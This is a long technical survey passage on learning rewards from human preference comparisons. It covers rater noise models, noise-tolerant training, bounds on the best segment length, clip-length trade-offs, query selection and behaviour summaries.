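| Skipping | Refuses to answer if both totals are below a threshold | Fewer refusals |
| Undecided | Declares a tie if the totals are close | Fewer ties |

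Only the short-sighted teacher gets worse as segments get longer. With γ = 0.9, the first half of a ten-step segment carries 37% of the weight, compared with 7% in a 50-step segment and 0.5% in a 100-step segment. Lee and colleagues assume that a person may remember and focus more on the end of a clip, but the value 0.9 was not estimated from human data. The psychology experiments suggest a different pattern. If an agent crashes early in a 100-step clip and then recovers, the short-sighted teacher almost ignores the crash, but a person who follows the peak-end rule still rates the agent lower because of it.

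Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods learned fairly well from teachers that answered without error, called ties or skipped queries. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped queries led to better results than perfect answers to every query. Both methods often did badly with a teacher whose answers were partly random and with one that reversed 10% of its answers.

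Later researchers have kept using these teachers. *RIME* (2024) uses them to test a method for filtering out wrong answers. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tests a method for serving users with different tastes, both on perfect answers and on answers with B-Pref noise. With 12 simulated users, the noise lowered satisfaction from 0.51 to 0.39 in one environment and made little difference in the other three. All the segments in that study were 25 steps long, so it did not test whether the method copes with the errors people make on long ones.

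### A learner that doubts its expert

*Programming by Feedback* links the chance of a mistake to the difference between the two demonstrations. Let z be the true lead of one demonstration over the other, and δ the smallest lead that the expert always recognises. Akrour and colleagues assume that

$$P(\text{prefers the first}) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < -\delta \\ \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{2\delta} & -\delta \le z \le \delta \\ 1 & z > \delta \end{cases}$$

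The learner does not know δ. It could look for one fixed value, which would be faster, but a single gross mistake could then stop it from ever finding the right utility. So it allows δ to change from one answer to the next and treats every value between 0 and a limit M as equally likely. Averaging the formula over those values gives, for a positive lead of up to M,

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{z}\right)$$

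With M = 1, the expert recognises a lead of 0.1 in 67% of cases, a lead of 0.25 in 80%, and a lead of 0.5 in 92%. When the lead exceeds M, the formula gives no chance of a mistake. This suits an expert who has trouble with close calls, but not one who looks away. If the expert misses a crash and picks a much worse run, the learner permanently rules out the true utility. The constant error rate of Christiano and colleagues handles such lapses better, because it leaves a 5% chance of a wrong answer however obvious the difference.

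The researchers tested the model on a grid of 25 squares with runs of 300 steps, averaging over 21 repetitions. They independently varied two limits, one that set how poor a simulated expert's judgement was and one that the learner assumed the expert had. Both took values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the learner never assumed that the expert's judgement was better than it actually was.

The expert's real competence mattered most for how well the robot learned. But at any level of real competence, the expert made more mistakes when the learner underestimated that competence. This happens because the learner chooses what to show next. If it assumes the expert makes many mistakes, it changes its estimate only a little after each answer and keeps showing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart, so the expert errs more often. A learner that assumes few mistakes from a competent expert improves faster,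 which makes the next comparisons easier. Sebag and colleagues conclude that a little caution about the expert's mistakes helps, but not too much.

If longer runs do cause more mistakes, this feedback loop would add to them, because each mistake slows the agent's progress and slower progress means more hard comparisons. The loop could also favour long runs, if they make the difference between two poor policies easier to see. The experiment kept the length at 300 steps, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

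Akrour and colleagues expect errors to become likely again near the end of training, when all the demonstrations are good and the differences between them are small. These late mistakes should do less harm, because the worse demonstration is nearly as good as the better one.

### How much can noise-tolerant training repair?

If mistakes are random, more answers can make up for them. If each answer has a probability ε of being reversed, the preferred option's margin above 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. For close pairs, the information per answer is multiplied by the square of this factor, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% are reversed, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

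Christiano and colleagues found that, in most of their Atari games, people's answers were often about as useful as a set of answers from a program that was 40% smaller. Wrong answers were one of several possible causes. If they were the only cause, the formula would put the error rate at about 11%, a little above the range that Ibarz and colleagues reported.

A learner can do better than collect more answers if it can tell which ones are wrong. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, train three reward models at once:

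1. Each model calculates its loss on every pair in a batch. The loss is high when the person's answer contradicts the model's scores.
2. Each model keeps the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss, on the assumption that these answers are probably correct.
3. It passes them to one of the other two models, which trains on them. A model that has begun to believe a wrong answer therefore doesn't keep confirming its own belief.

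The agent also gets one to three recordings of an expert performing the task, which it imitates before and during training. Huang and colleagues tested the method on three robot-arm tasks with segments of 50 steps and reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of a program's answers at random. With 40% reversed, the agents still succeeded in about 80% of attempts. Success rates improved on those of other methods with the same number of recordings by nearly 40% for pressing a button, 60% for opening a drawer and 70% for using a hammer. The recordings contribute a lot to this because they contain no ranking noise. But they require an expert who can do the task, and comparisons were meant to remove that need.

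Random reversals are the easiest kind of error to filter out because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. If raters always favour runs that end well, the model can learn that bias. The biased answers will then have a low loss, and the filter may discard the accurate ones. Huang's group also tried answers from a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. Its mistakes are unlikely to be purely random. Up to 40% of its answers were wrong, but the method still improved success at opening the drawer by more than 40%. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one task.

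Having several raters helps if they make different mistakes. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, the reward model learns a trust value α for each rater along with the scores, and the probability that this rater prefers A becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (R_A - R_B)}}$$

If A leads by 1, a rater with α = 1 should choose it 73% of the time, one with α = 0 half the time, and one with α = −1 27% of the time. Answers from the rater with α = −1 are as informative as those from the rater with α = 1, once the learner reverses them. The raters can judge different pairs, as long as each answer is labelled with its rater.

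The method cannot determine from the answers alone which raters are right. Reversing all the scores and trust values leaves every prediction unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed scores would do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by starting with equal trust in every rater, so that the majority sets the direction of the scores. In their synthetic tests, this approach found the right direction in about 99% of cases where most raters were reliable.

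Errors that come with length are harder for the learner to correct. If every rater forgets the middle of a long run, they all agree, so the learner gives them all high trust values. Each rater also has only one trust value, so a rater who is careful with ten-second clips and careless with ten-minute ones gets an average that fits neither. A learner could estimate separate values for short and long demonstrations, but this would only reduce the weight of the long ones. To correct a bias that all the raters share, it would need evidence that does not depend on their memory, such as the known outcome of a run or a second judgement of the same run in shorter pieces.

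## Is there a best length?

If longer demonstrations have both benefits and costs, there should be a best length somewhere in between. Assmus and colleagues analyse where it lies for SP3O, their method for training an agent from comparisons of segments without a reward model. SP3O repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy. The system cuts the trajectories into segments of L steps and pairs them at random.
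2. Several evaluators say which segment of each pair is better.
3. The system turns their votes into an estimated lead by using the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse. If 30 of 50 votes go to A, its lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.
4. The system makes the actions in the better segment more likely and those in the worse one less likely, in proportion to the lead.

The evaluators' votes are supposed to reflect the rewards in a segment plus a guess at later rewards if the agent keeps behaving the same way. Evaluators need to know less to judge this than to judge regret, because they don't have to work out the best possible behaviour.

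### Two sources of error

Suppose that people view a fixed number of steps before each change to the policy. The learner uses the segments to estimate how good the current policy is. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in this estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

- L is the number of steps in a segment.
- N is the total number of steps viewed, counting both segments of each pair.
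- γ is the discount factor.
- δ is the chance that the error exceeds the bound after all.
- ν is the most by which a person's guess about the future can be wrong.

The first term comes from having too few segments. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, so the discounted total for a segment and everything after it lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values in this range differs from its expected value by at most the width of the range times √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), again with probability 1 − δ. A pair takes 2L steps to view, so N steps are enough for n = N/(2L) pairs, and substituting this n gives the first term. Segments four times as long leave a quarter as many values to average, which doubles this error bound.

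The second term comes from the guess about what follows the segment, which discounting multiplies by γ^(L−1). In the worst case, every guess is wrong by ν in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce the error. With one-step segments, the full error ν remains no matter how many answers people give.

If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ν = 20, for example, the value of a policy lies between 0 and 100, and people can misjudge the future by up to 20 points.

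| Steps per segment | Error from the guess | Error from too few segments, N = 100,000 | Bound | Error from too few segments, N = 1,000,000 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.6 | 20.6 | 0.2 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 16.5 | 1.4 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| 230 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 368 | 0.5 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

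The bound is lowest at about 230 steps when people view 100,000 steps in total, and at about 368 when they view a million. A larger budget favours longer segments because it reduces only the first error, so the guess accounts for more of the remaining error. The exact length matters little near the minimum. With the smaller budget, any length from about 135 to 380 steps keeps the bound within 10% of its lowest value. Christiano and colleagues showed their robots at 10 to 40 steps a second, and at those speeds 230 steps would last about 6 to 23 seconds.

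The result depends heavily on ν, which nobody has measured. If people misjudge the future by at most 10 points instead of 20, the best length for the smaller budget drops to about 135 steps. At 8 points, the best length is only one step, because their guesses are then accurate enough that people should give as many answers as possible.

The bound also treats each judgement as a number, although SP3O receives votes. If 60% of all evaluators would prefer A, the share in a sample of 50 will often fall anywhere between 53% and 67%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.12 to 0.71. The bound does not include this sampling error. Unlike the earlier calculations with step rewards, it also does not favour long segments for containing more information, because even a one-step segment's total includes a guess at the entire future, and the learner only averages the totals.

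### Tests on simulated robots

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that use no reward model. Two of them, P3O and Online DPO, compare whole trajectories. The third, ZPG, compares trajectories from before and after small random changes to a policy. The researchers tested the methods on Ant (a four-legged robot), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Swimmer, using runs of different lengths.

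Every method collected ten trajectories at each of 100 updates. P3O and Online DPO compared all 45 possible pairs, or 90,000 steps of viewing per update for 1,000-step trajectories. SP3O compared segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, using enough pairs to match that total. When the trajectories were longest, SP3O beat every other method on each robot with at least one of its three segment lengths. On Swimmer, SP3O's average reward per step rose as the trajectories got longer, while that of the other three methods fell.

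A program supplied the answers, and the researchers adjusted it so that the same lead per step gave the same probability of a correct choice for segments and trajectories of any length. A lead of 0.1 per step, for example, always gave 73%. This kept answers about long trajectories from becoming too predictable to be useful, a problem that might have made trajectories look worse. The amount of viewing was equal, but with 50-step segments SP3O received answers on 900 pairs per update instead of 45. If a person had answered, the fixed time that each query takes would have added up to 20 times as much.

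In a separate test on HalfCheetah, the researchers looked for the best segment length. They tried eight lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, from a sixteenth to twice the original 90,000 steps per update, and averaged the results over 4,000 training runs. The best length increased with the budget, as the formula predicts.

However, the bound matches the results only in direction. With γ = 0.99, which they used for this robot, the bound is lowest either at a single step or above 50 steps, whatever the budget and however poor the guesses. So it cannot explain a best length between 5 and 40 steps.

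The simulated judge also made no guesses of the kind that the bound describes. The program replaced a person's view of the future with the sum of the rewards that the agent actually collected in the rest of the run. A run can be lucky or unlucky, but that is different from misunderstanding what the agent will do. Using the actual rewards also meant that the judge compared the same total at every segment length, namely all the rewards from the start of the segment onwards. L changed only how many actions received credit for this total. The best length may therefore have increased because of how the learner uses the judge's answers, and the test does not show whether people's guesses would have the same effect.

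The experiments used far more votes than people could provide. Each pair received 50 simulated votes, which adds up to 45 million in one training run with five-step segments and the original budget. Even the smallest budget with the longest segments required about 350,000 votes, or 470 hours of work at the 750 answers an hour that Ibarz and colleagues reported. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and they suggest using rules or AI systems as judges instead of people.

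Results on other simulated robots vary. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), which trains agents from recorded behaviour, compared segments of 200 and 25 steps on tasks for a walking robot. The researchers expected the longer segments to work better, but both lengths did about equally well in most cases. The researchers suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short segment already contains what matters. But in *LEMUR*, segment length had a larger effect than choosing queries by the reward model's uncertainty, which brought a small but consistent improvement.

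### When raters judge only what they see

If ratings don't involve a guess about the future, there is one less reason to use long segments. Du and colleagues study thumbs-up ratings that depend only on the rewards inside the segment, and their results favour short segments. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to tasks with too many situations to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

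They prove that, on the hardest tasks, no algorithm can keep the reward it loses while learning below a quantity proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)\sqrt{m}$$

where H is again the number of steps in a run, m the number of segments and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward for one step. The exponential factor is the same as in the limit that Du and colleagues proved, and it falls as the number of segments rises. But √m grows, so the product has a minimum. It lies at m = H$r_{\max}$, where the largest possible total for a segment is 1.

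With runs of 100 steps and a largest reward of 0.5, the product is about 39 for 10 segments, 16 for 20, 12 for 50 and 13 for 100, so two-step segments come out best and single steps are almost as good. If the largest reward were 0.01, the same rule would give a single segment of all 100 steps. A limit for the hardest tasks gives only a rough idea of the best length, but this one agrees with the earlier calculation for comparisons, in which medium-length clips were the most informative. The best length varies between tasks because it depends on how much each step matters.

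Liu and colleagues also allowed the learner to cut each run at any point and found that equal segments gave the best guarantee. For example, if a run has 20 steps with a largest reward of 0.5 and is cut in two, the part of the guarantee that depends on the cut is about 300 for two segments of 10 steps, but about 1,800 for segments of 15 and 5. This part is a sum over the segments, and lengthening one segment adds more to it than shortening the other removes. The analysis assumes that people can judge any segment, wherever it begins. Du and colleagues give passing through an intersection and parking a car as examples of segments that people can focus on, and such manoeuvres rarely take the same amount of time.

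### Adding fixed time and growing errors

The SP3O bound leaves out two things that matter when people do the judging, one of which is the fixed time per query. Suppose people watch both segments side by side at 30 steps a second and need 3 more seconds per query. Those 3 seconds add as much time as making both segments 90 steps longer. If the total time stays at what 100,000 steps would take without this overhead, the best length rises from about 230 steps to about 250. The fixed time matters little here because watching segments of 230 steps takes more than twice as long as the overhead.

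The other omission is human error that grows with length. A simple model, with L in seconds, illustrates what changes when longer clips can also make judgements worse. Its numbers do not come from data.

Let the typical lead of one clip over the other be √L, as it would be if the lead changed at random from moment to moment. Let the typical error in the person's impression be

$$\sqrt{c^2 + d^2L^2}$$

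where c stands for errors that occur at any length, such as misunderstanding the situation, and dL for errors that grow with the clip. If leads and errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{c^2+d^2L^2}}\right)$$

The square of the fraction inside the brackets is 1/(c²/L + d²L). As L grows, c²/L shrinks and d²L grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at L = c/d, so people's comparisons are most accurate at this length.

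If a person picks the better clip with probability p, their answer gives 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. This is zero when p is 50% and one when the person is always right. The table uses c = 2, d = 0.1 and a time of 3 + L seconds per query.

| Clip length | Correct answers | Bits per answer | Queries per hour | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 65% | 0.06 | 900 | 57 |
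| 2 seconds | 70% | 0.11 | 720 | 81 |
| 4.5 seconds | 76% | 0.20 | 480 | 95 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 0.29 | 277 | 79 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 0.32 | 157 | 50 |
| 60 seconds | 78% | 0.24 | 57 | 14 |
| 200 seconds | 70% | 0.11 | 18 | 2 |

People are most accurate with 20-second clips, but they provide the most information per hour with clips of about 4.5 seconds. Lengthening clips from 4.5 to 20 seconds increases the information per answer by about 60% but triples the time per query. Clips of 2 and 200 seconds produce equally accurate answers, but the 2-second clips yield 40 times as much information per hour.

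If longer clips take more time to judge, the most efficient length must be shorter than the most accurate one. Accuracy stops rising at 20 seconds, so cutting a second from a 20-second clip saves a second and barely lowers accuracy. Shortening the clip is worthwhile until each further cut reduces the information per answer by the same percentage as the time per query.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the two lengths in different ways:

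| Change | Most accurate length | Most efficient length | Bits per hour at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | about 4.5 seconds | 95 |
| Fixed time of 10 seconds instead of 3 | 20 seconds | about 7.5 seconds | 53 |
| Growing errors halved (d = 0.05) | 40 seconds | about 5 seconds | 97 |
| Constant errors much smaller (c = 0.3) | 3 seconds | about 1 second | 485 |

Halving the errors that grow with length doubles the most accurate length but hardly changes the most efficient one. Even if d is zero, so that accuracy never declines, the most efficient length is only about 5 seconds. In this model, clips of a few seconds are most efficient because watching takes time and each further second adds less to accuracy than the one before. The case for short clips therefore doesn't depend on the unproven claim that people misjudge long ones.

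The last row is more realistic for simple tasks. With clips of about 1.7 seconds, c = 0.3 gives an error rate of 8%, which is within the range that Ibarz and colleagues reported. The original numbers would give more than 30%. With c = 0.3, the most efficient clip lasts about a second, close to the one or two seconds that researchers have usually chosen. In harder tasks, where people need longer to see which behaviour is better, c and both lengths would be larger.

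But the model measures only how much people's answers reveal about which clip is better. Even thousands of accurately compared short clips may not show a rare event such as the dropped cup, and collecting answers faster doesn't correct a mistake that all raters share.

### A measurement from video quality

Researchers who study video compression also have to choose how long their clips should be, and they have partly tested the effect of length. In *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) asked 24 students to compare original videos with distorted versions. The clips in each pair played one after the other and lasted 1.5, 3, 5, 7 or 10 seconds. At each length, every student watched 20 pairs, made from four videos with five kinds of distortion, and scored the quality of both clips.

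The researchers measured accuracy by how much higher the original scored than the distorted version. This measure reflects how clearly people noticed the distortion, not how often they picked the right clip. The average gap was 24 points out of 100. It widened as the clips grew from 1.5 to 7 seconds, then narrowed slightly at 10. The differences between clip lengths were small, and only those between 1.5 seconds and the three longest lengths were statistically significant. The curve has the same general shape as the one in the illustration, but the drop at 10 seconds could be chance.

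Length mattered most when the distortion was moderate. With heavy distortion, people saw the problem even in the shortest clips, and with very light distortion, longer clips helped less. This suggests that the best length for agent demonstrations may change during training, since clips long enough for people to tell a good policy from a bad one may be too short for comparing two good ones.

The content mattered too. Three of the four videos followed the general pattern, but the gap for a video of bottles kept widening up to 10 seconds. In its last three seconds the camera stopped moving and some text was visible, which probably made the distortion easier to see in the longer clip.

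Mercer Moss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people gave higher quality scores to clips of one to four minutes than to clips of 10 to 30 seconds. The experimenters suggested that viewers of the longer clips paid more attention to the content and became less critical of the picture. A person watching an agent for several minutes might similarly become absorbed in the task and overlook faults in how the agent performs it, though judging behaviour, unlike judging picture quality, requires attention to the content.

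Mercer Moss and colleagues recommend clips of 5 seconds, even though the gap was widest at 7. If voting takes 5 seconds, comparing two 5-second clips takes 15 seconds, while comparing two 10-second clips takes 25. The shorter clips therefore save 40% of the time without a significant loss of accuracy. When the researchers asked participants for the shortest length they felt confident judging, 12 named 5 seconds, 8 named 3, and nobody named the usual standard of 10.

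By the same arithmetic, even shorter clips might be better. A pair of 1.5-second clips would take 8 seconds to judge, so a person could judge 450 pairs an hour instead of 240. The loss of accuracy at 1.5 seconds was statistically significant but small, and the extra answers might have more than made up for it.

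## How should a set of queries be designed?

Mercer Moss and colleagues arrived at 5 seconds by showing people the same videos at several lengths. Designers can run a smaller version of that test before collecting comparisons of agent behaviour. Models of the best length, including the bound by Assmus and colleagues, depend on how badly people misjudge the particular task, and a designer can hardly know that without testing it.

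### Piloting several lengths

A pilot could run as follows:

1. Choose about four lengths, each roughly three times the last, such as 2, 6, 20 and 60 seconds.
2. Take moments from runs of good, middling and poor policies, and cut a clip of each length around every moment. Show any one person each moment at only one length.
3. Mix the lengths in random order and record the time from the appearance of a pair to the answer, including replays.
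4. Have two people judge every pair, and show each of them some pairs again a few days later with left and right swapped.

If the clips play side by side and each query takes 3 seconds beyond the playing time, one pair at each of these lengths takes 100 seconds in total. A person can judge 20 pairs per length in 33 minutes, or 50 in 83 minutes.

The repeated pairs give a rough error rate. If a person errs with probability ε each time, independently, two answers to the same query agree with probability q = (1 − ε)² + ε². Solving for ε gives

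$$\varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2q - 1}}{2}$$

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge pairs of written answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, which corresponds to an error rate of 20%. Consistency was 74% (an error rate of about 15%) where they had first called one answer much better, but only 59% (about 29%) where they had first called it slightly better. The researchers left the slightly better pairs out when they tested their models. Figures for clips may differ, but the gap between clear and close pairs is a reason to include both in a pilot.

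Consistency within one person and agreement between two people measure different things. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time but agree with each other only 70% of the time, they probably want different behaviour or understand the task differently, and changing the clip length won't help. Neither measure detects a bias that everyone shares, such as giving too much weight to the ending of a run.

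Differences in labelling time also need careful interpretation, because some people work faster than others. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method that uses response times as a clue to how strong a preference is, compares times only for texts of similar length labelled by the same annotator. It also notes that annotators may skim long texts. In a video pilot, skimming is easy to detect, because nobody can watch a 60-second pair in 40 seconds at normal speed.

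A pilot with 50 pairs can rule out a bad length but is too small to find the best one. When agreement is near 80%, its standard error is about 6 percentage points. Reliably distinguishing 75% agreement from 85% takes about 250 pairs at each length.

### Starting both clips from the same state

In the regret model, the shared start that Wilson and colleagues used has a clear benefit. The value of the starting state cancels, and in a task without chance the difference in regret is

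$$\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A) = \left(\sum_{t \in A} r_t + V^*(s_L^A)\right) - \left(\sum_{t \in B} r_t + V^*(s_L^B)\right)$$

Knox and colleagues found that people adjusted for a segment's starting state only about half as much as the regret model requires. If both segments start in the same state, this error cancels out, because the adjustment is the same for both, whatever its size.

In their work on influencing raters, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switched between experiments from pairs with different starts to pairs with the same start. Among raters they had not tried to influence, the regret model predicted 56% of answers before the switch and about 69% after it. They also changed how they chose the pairs, recruited people and worded the question, so the shared starts may explain only part of the rise.

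Two short segments from the same start can be hard to tell apart. If two policies choose different actions at one step in ten, and both the policies and the environment are deterministic, 35% of pairs are still identical after 10 steps, but fewer than 1% after 50. Pairs with a shared start may therefore need longer segments, or the segments can start just before the policies diverge.

If the agent cannot restart from a chosen state, the system can pair recorded segments that begin in similar situations. Failing that, it can pair segments from the same stage of the task, as *STAIR* does. *STAIR* also sampled only segments that began before step 100, by which time the task was complete, so raters did not have to compare two robots that had already finished.

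### Offering "equal" and "cannot tell"

The learner should treat "equal" and "cannot tell" as different answers. A rater who answers "equal" judged the two clips about equally good, while one who answers "cannot tell" may suspect a large difference that the clips don't show.

The usual method counts an "equal" answer as half a vote for each clip. The loss is then −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A. This is lowest at p = 50%, so fitting pulls the clips' total scores together. The system drops pairs marked "cannot tell", as Christiano's and Hatgis-Kessell's groups did. A single button for both answers would train the model to score two clips as equally good when the rater was only missing context.

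Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, replaced the half vote with an explicit model of when people see no difference. Let δ be the smallest difference that a person can perceive. Then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + R_B - R_A}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + R_A - R_B}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

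With δ = 1, the value used in most of the experiments, the person answers "about equal" 46% of the time when the scores are equal. When A leads by 2, they choose A 73% of the time, "about equal" 22% and B 5%. Without the "about equal" option, they would choose B 12% of the time, so the option removes more than half of the wrong answers in this case. An "about equal" answer is also still compatible with a modest lead, whereas counting it as half a vote for each always pulls the difference towards zero.

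In simulations of four tasks by Bıyık and colleagues, letting people answer "about equal" consistently reduced wrong answers and made learning faster. When the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers, learning was slower in three of the four tasks. But the simulated people chose their answers using the same kind of formula as the learner, and the researchers did not offer the "about equal" option in their studies with real people.

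Other researchers disagree about how freely to let raters decline to choose. Taranovic and colleagues gave their raters no tie option, and the volunteers for *Residual Reward Models* had one but were supposed to avoid it, presumably because people might use it to save effort. In one experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, untrained raters answered "can't tell" 27 times in 500, and raters trained to follow a rule did so 3 or 9 times, depending on the rule. Few answers were lost, though the clips were only three moves long and the raters knew the task well.

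### Choosing pairs that a person can answer

A learner that picks its own queries can pick ones that a person can't usefully answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has to learn how fast its user would like it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better would rule out half the range whatever the answer, but the two speeds look the same to a person.

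The remedy is to include the person's likely errors when calculating what an answer is worth. The system estimates the expected information in three steps:

1. It draws M reward functions from those that fit the answers so far.
2. For each candidate pair, it calculates the probability $p_m$ that a person with reward function m would choose A.
3. It picks the pair with the highest value of

$$I \approx h(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)$$

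Here h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_m$. The second term is high when the person would find the choice difficult.

In the merging example, suppose the user's reward falls by 1 for every mile per hour away from their favourite speed, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The rewards for 24.9 and 25.1 mph then differ by at most 0.2, so the user picks the better speed at most 55% of the time.

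| Speeds compared | Information if the person never errs | Information from a Bradley-Terry judge |
|---|---|---|
| 24.9 and 25.1 mph | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 24 and 26 mph | 1 bit | 0.42 bits |
| 22 and 28 mph | 1 bit | 0.76 bits |

Bıyık and colleagues compared this rule with volume removal, an older method that selects pairs whose answer is hard to predict. They prove that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score under volume removal. In their user studies, 15 people answered 30 queries for each of two simulated tasks, and 12 people did so for a real robot arm. Half the queries came from each method, in random order. People found the information-based queries significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart and preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from these queries.

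These tasks had a handful of known features. When the reward model is a neural network, the spread of plausible reward functions is harder to estimate, and choosing queries by the model's uncertainty helped only slightly in *LEMUR*. Selecting queries can also waste people's time. In another study by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each query with volume removal, and several participants complained. Answering a two-second query takes about a ninth of that time, so the system should prepare queries in advance.

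Their method can also subtract a penalty from each query's information, and it stops asking when every query's penalty exceeds its information. If the penalty were labelling time, the system could choose a clip length for each pair and show a longer clip only when the extra information justified the extra seconds, but they did not test this. The penalty in their main test favoured pairs that differ mostly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. Such pairs should also help with credit assignment, because the labeller's choice has one likely cause.

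### Adding context without lengthening the segment

The clip a person watches can be longer than the segment the learner scores. In Qbert, for example, two seconds of lead-in footage, clearly marked as background, can show which blocks had already changed colour, while the learner still assigns credit only to the original steps.

With clips side by side and 3 seconds of fixed time per query, the lead-in lengthens a query with two-second clips from 5 seconds to 7 and cuts the number of answers per hour from 720 to 514. To provide as much information per hour about which clip is better, it must raise the share of correct answers from 70% to about 74%. A still frame or a caption such as "has already picked up the parcel" may do the same job in less time. Playback control adds no time when people don't use it, and the number of replays can be used to identify unclear clips.

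Showing the outcome of the run is riskier. If a caption reports that the robot later dropped the cup, people will rate the clip lower, and a reward model that scores only the steps in the clip will learn to give those steps lower scores. Raters should see the outcome only if the model also accounts for what happens after the clip. The instruction to raters should match what the model scores, either "judge only the marked part" or "take into account where it leads".

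Researchers have made opposite choices about displaying scores. The interface for *Residual Reward Models* showed each segment's total reward to help people decide close calls. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which tested how well people understand a game-playing agent from short videos, removed the points, lives and remaining moves from the screen to avoid biasing viewers. For preference collection, hiding the score seems safer, because designers have little reason to ask people unless they distrust the score, and a score they distrust should not influence the answers.

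### Showing extracts from long runs

If a run is too long to watch and random clips are likely to miss what matters, the system can select the important moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a widely used rule for doing this. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, the importance of a state s is

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the total reward that follows from action a. A state is important if the wrong action there would be costly. While the agent runs in simulation, the algorithm adds each state that is more important than the least important one in the summary, which drops out, and includes the steps around it. A variant avoids near-duplicates by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary.

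In the original study, people assessed agents' capabilities more accurately from these summaries than from baseline summaries, and the variant improved their assessments further. Clips usually seem to last a few seconds. *Interestingness Elements* used highlights of 21 steps, or about 5 seconds, and compared them with single sequences of up to 80 steps.

The selection rule can hide the faults that people need to see, because it relies on the agent's own value estimates. Suppose a robot approaches a doorway and estimates that going through is worth 10 and hitting the frame is worth 2. The importance is the difference, 8, so the doorway goes into the summary. When the robot carries a cup, it estimates a firm grip at 9.9 and a loose one at 10, because it has never learned that dropping cups is bad. The importance is only 0.1, so the summary leaves out the moment when the cup falls. In preference-based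 learning, the estimates come from the learned reward, so the summary can leave out behaviour that the reward model has not learned to penalise.

Summaries can also make different agents look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents tend to find the same states important, such as reaching the goal or escaping danger. If they act similarly there, their summaries may look similar even when one agent is much better overall. The paper instead shows moments when the two policies disagree. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) likewise builds its summaries for comparing robots. Showing disagreements suits a comparison query because moments where two agents behave identically don't help people choose between them, but it cannot reveal a fault that both agents share.

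These methods were designed to help people understand finished agents, and the studies don't test whether a reward model learns better from selected extracts. It seems prudent to include some random clips, because their selection doesn't depend on the agent's estimates. The learner should also assign credit only to the extracts, because the answer contains no evidence about steps the person never saw.

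### Asking for more than a choice

People who compare two clips often notice more than which one is better. In the earlier example of the robot that spilled a drink, the reason "got further" would have shown that the learner should not credit the spill.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested collecting reasons along with preferences, using a simulated off-road robot. In each of 350 queries, the person compared two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, picked the better one and ticked one or more reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. Three tick boxes can add at most three bits of information to an answer.

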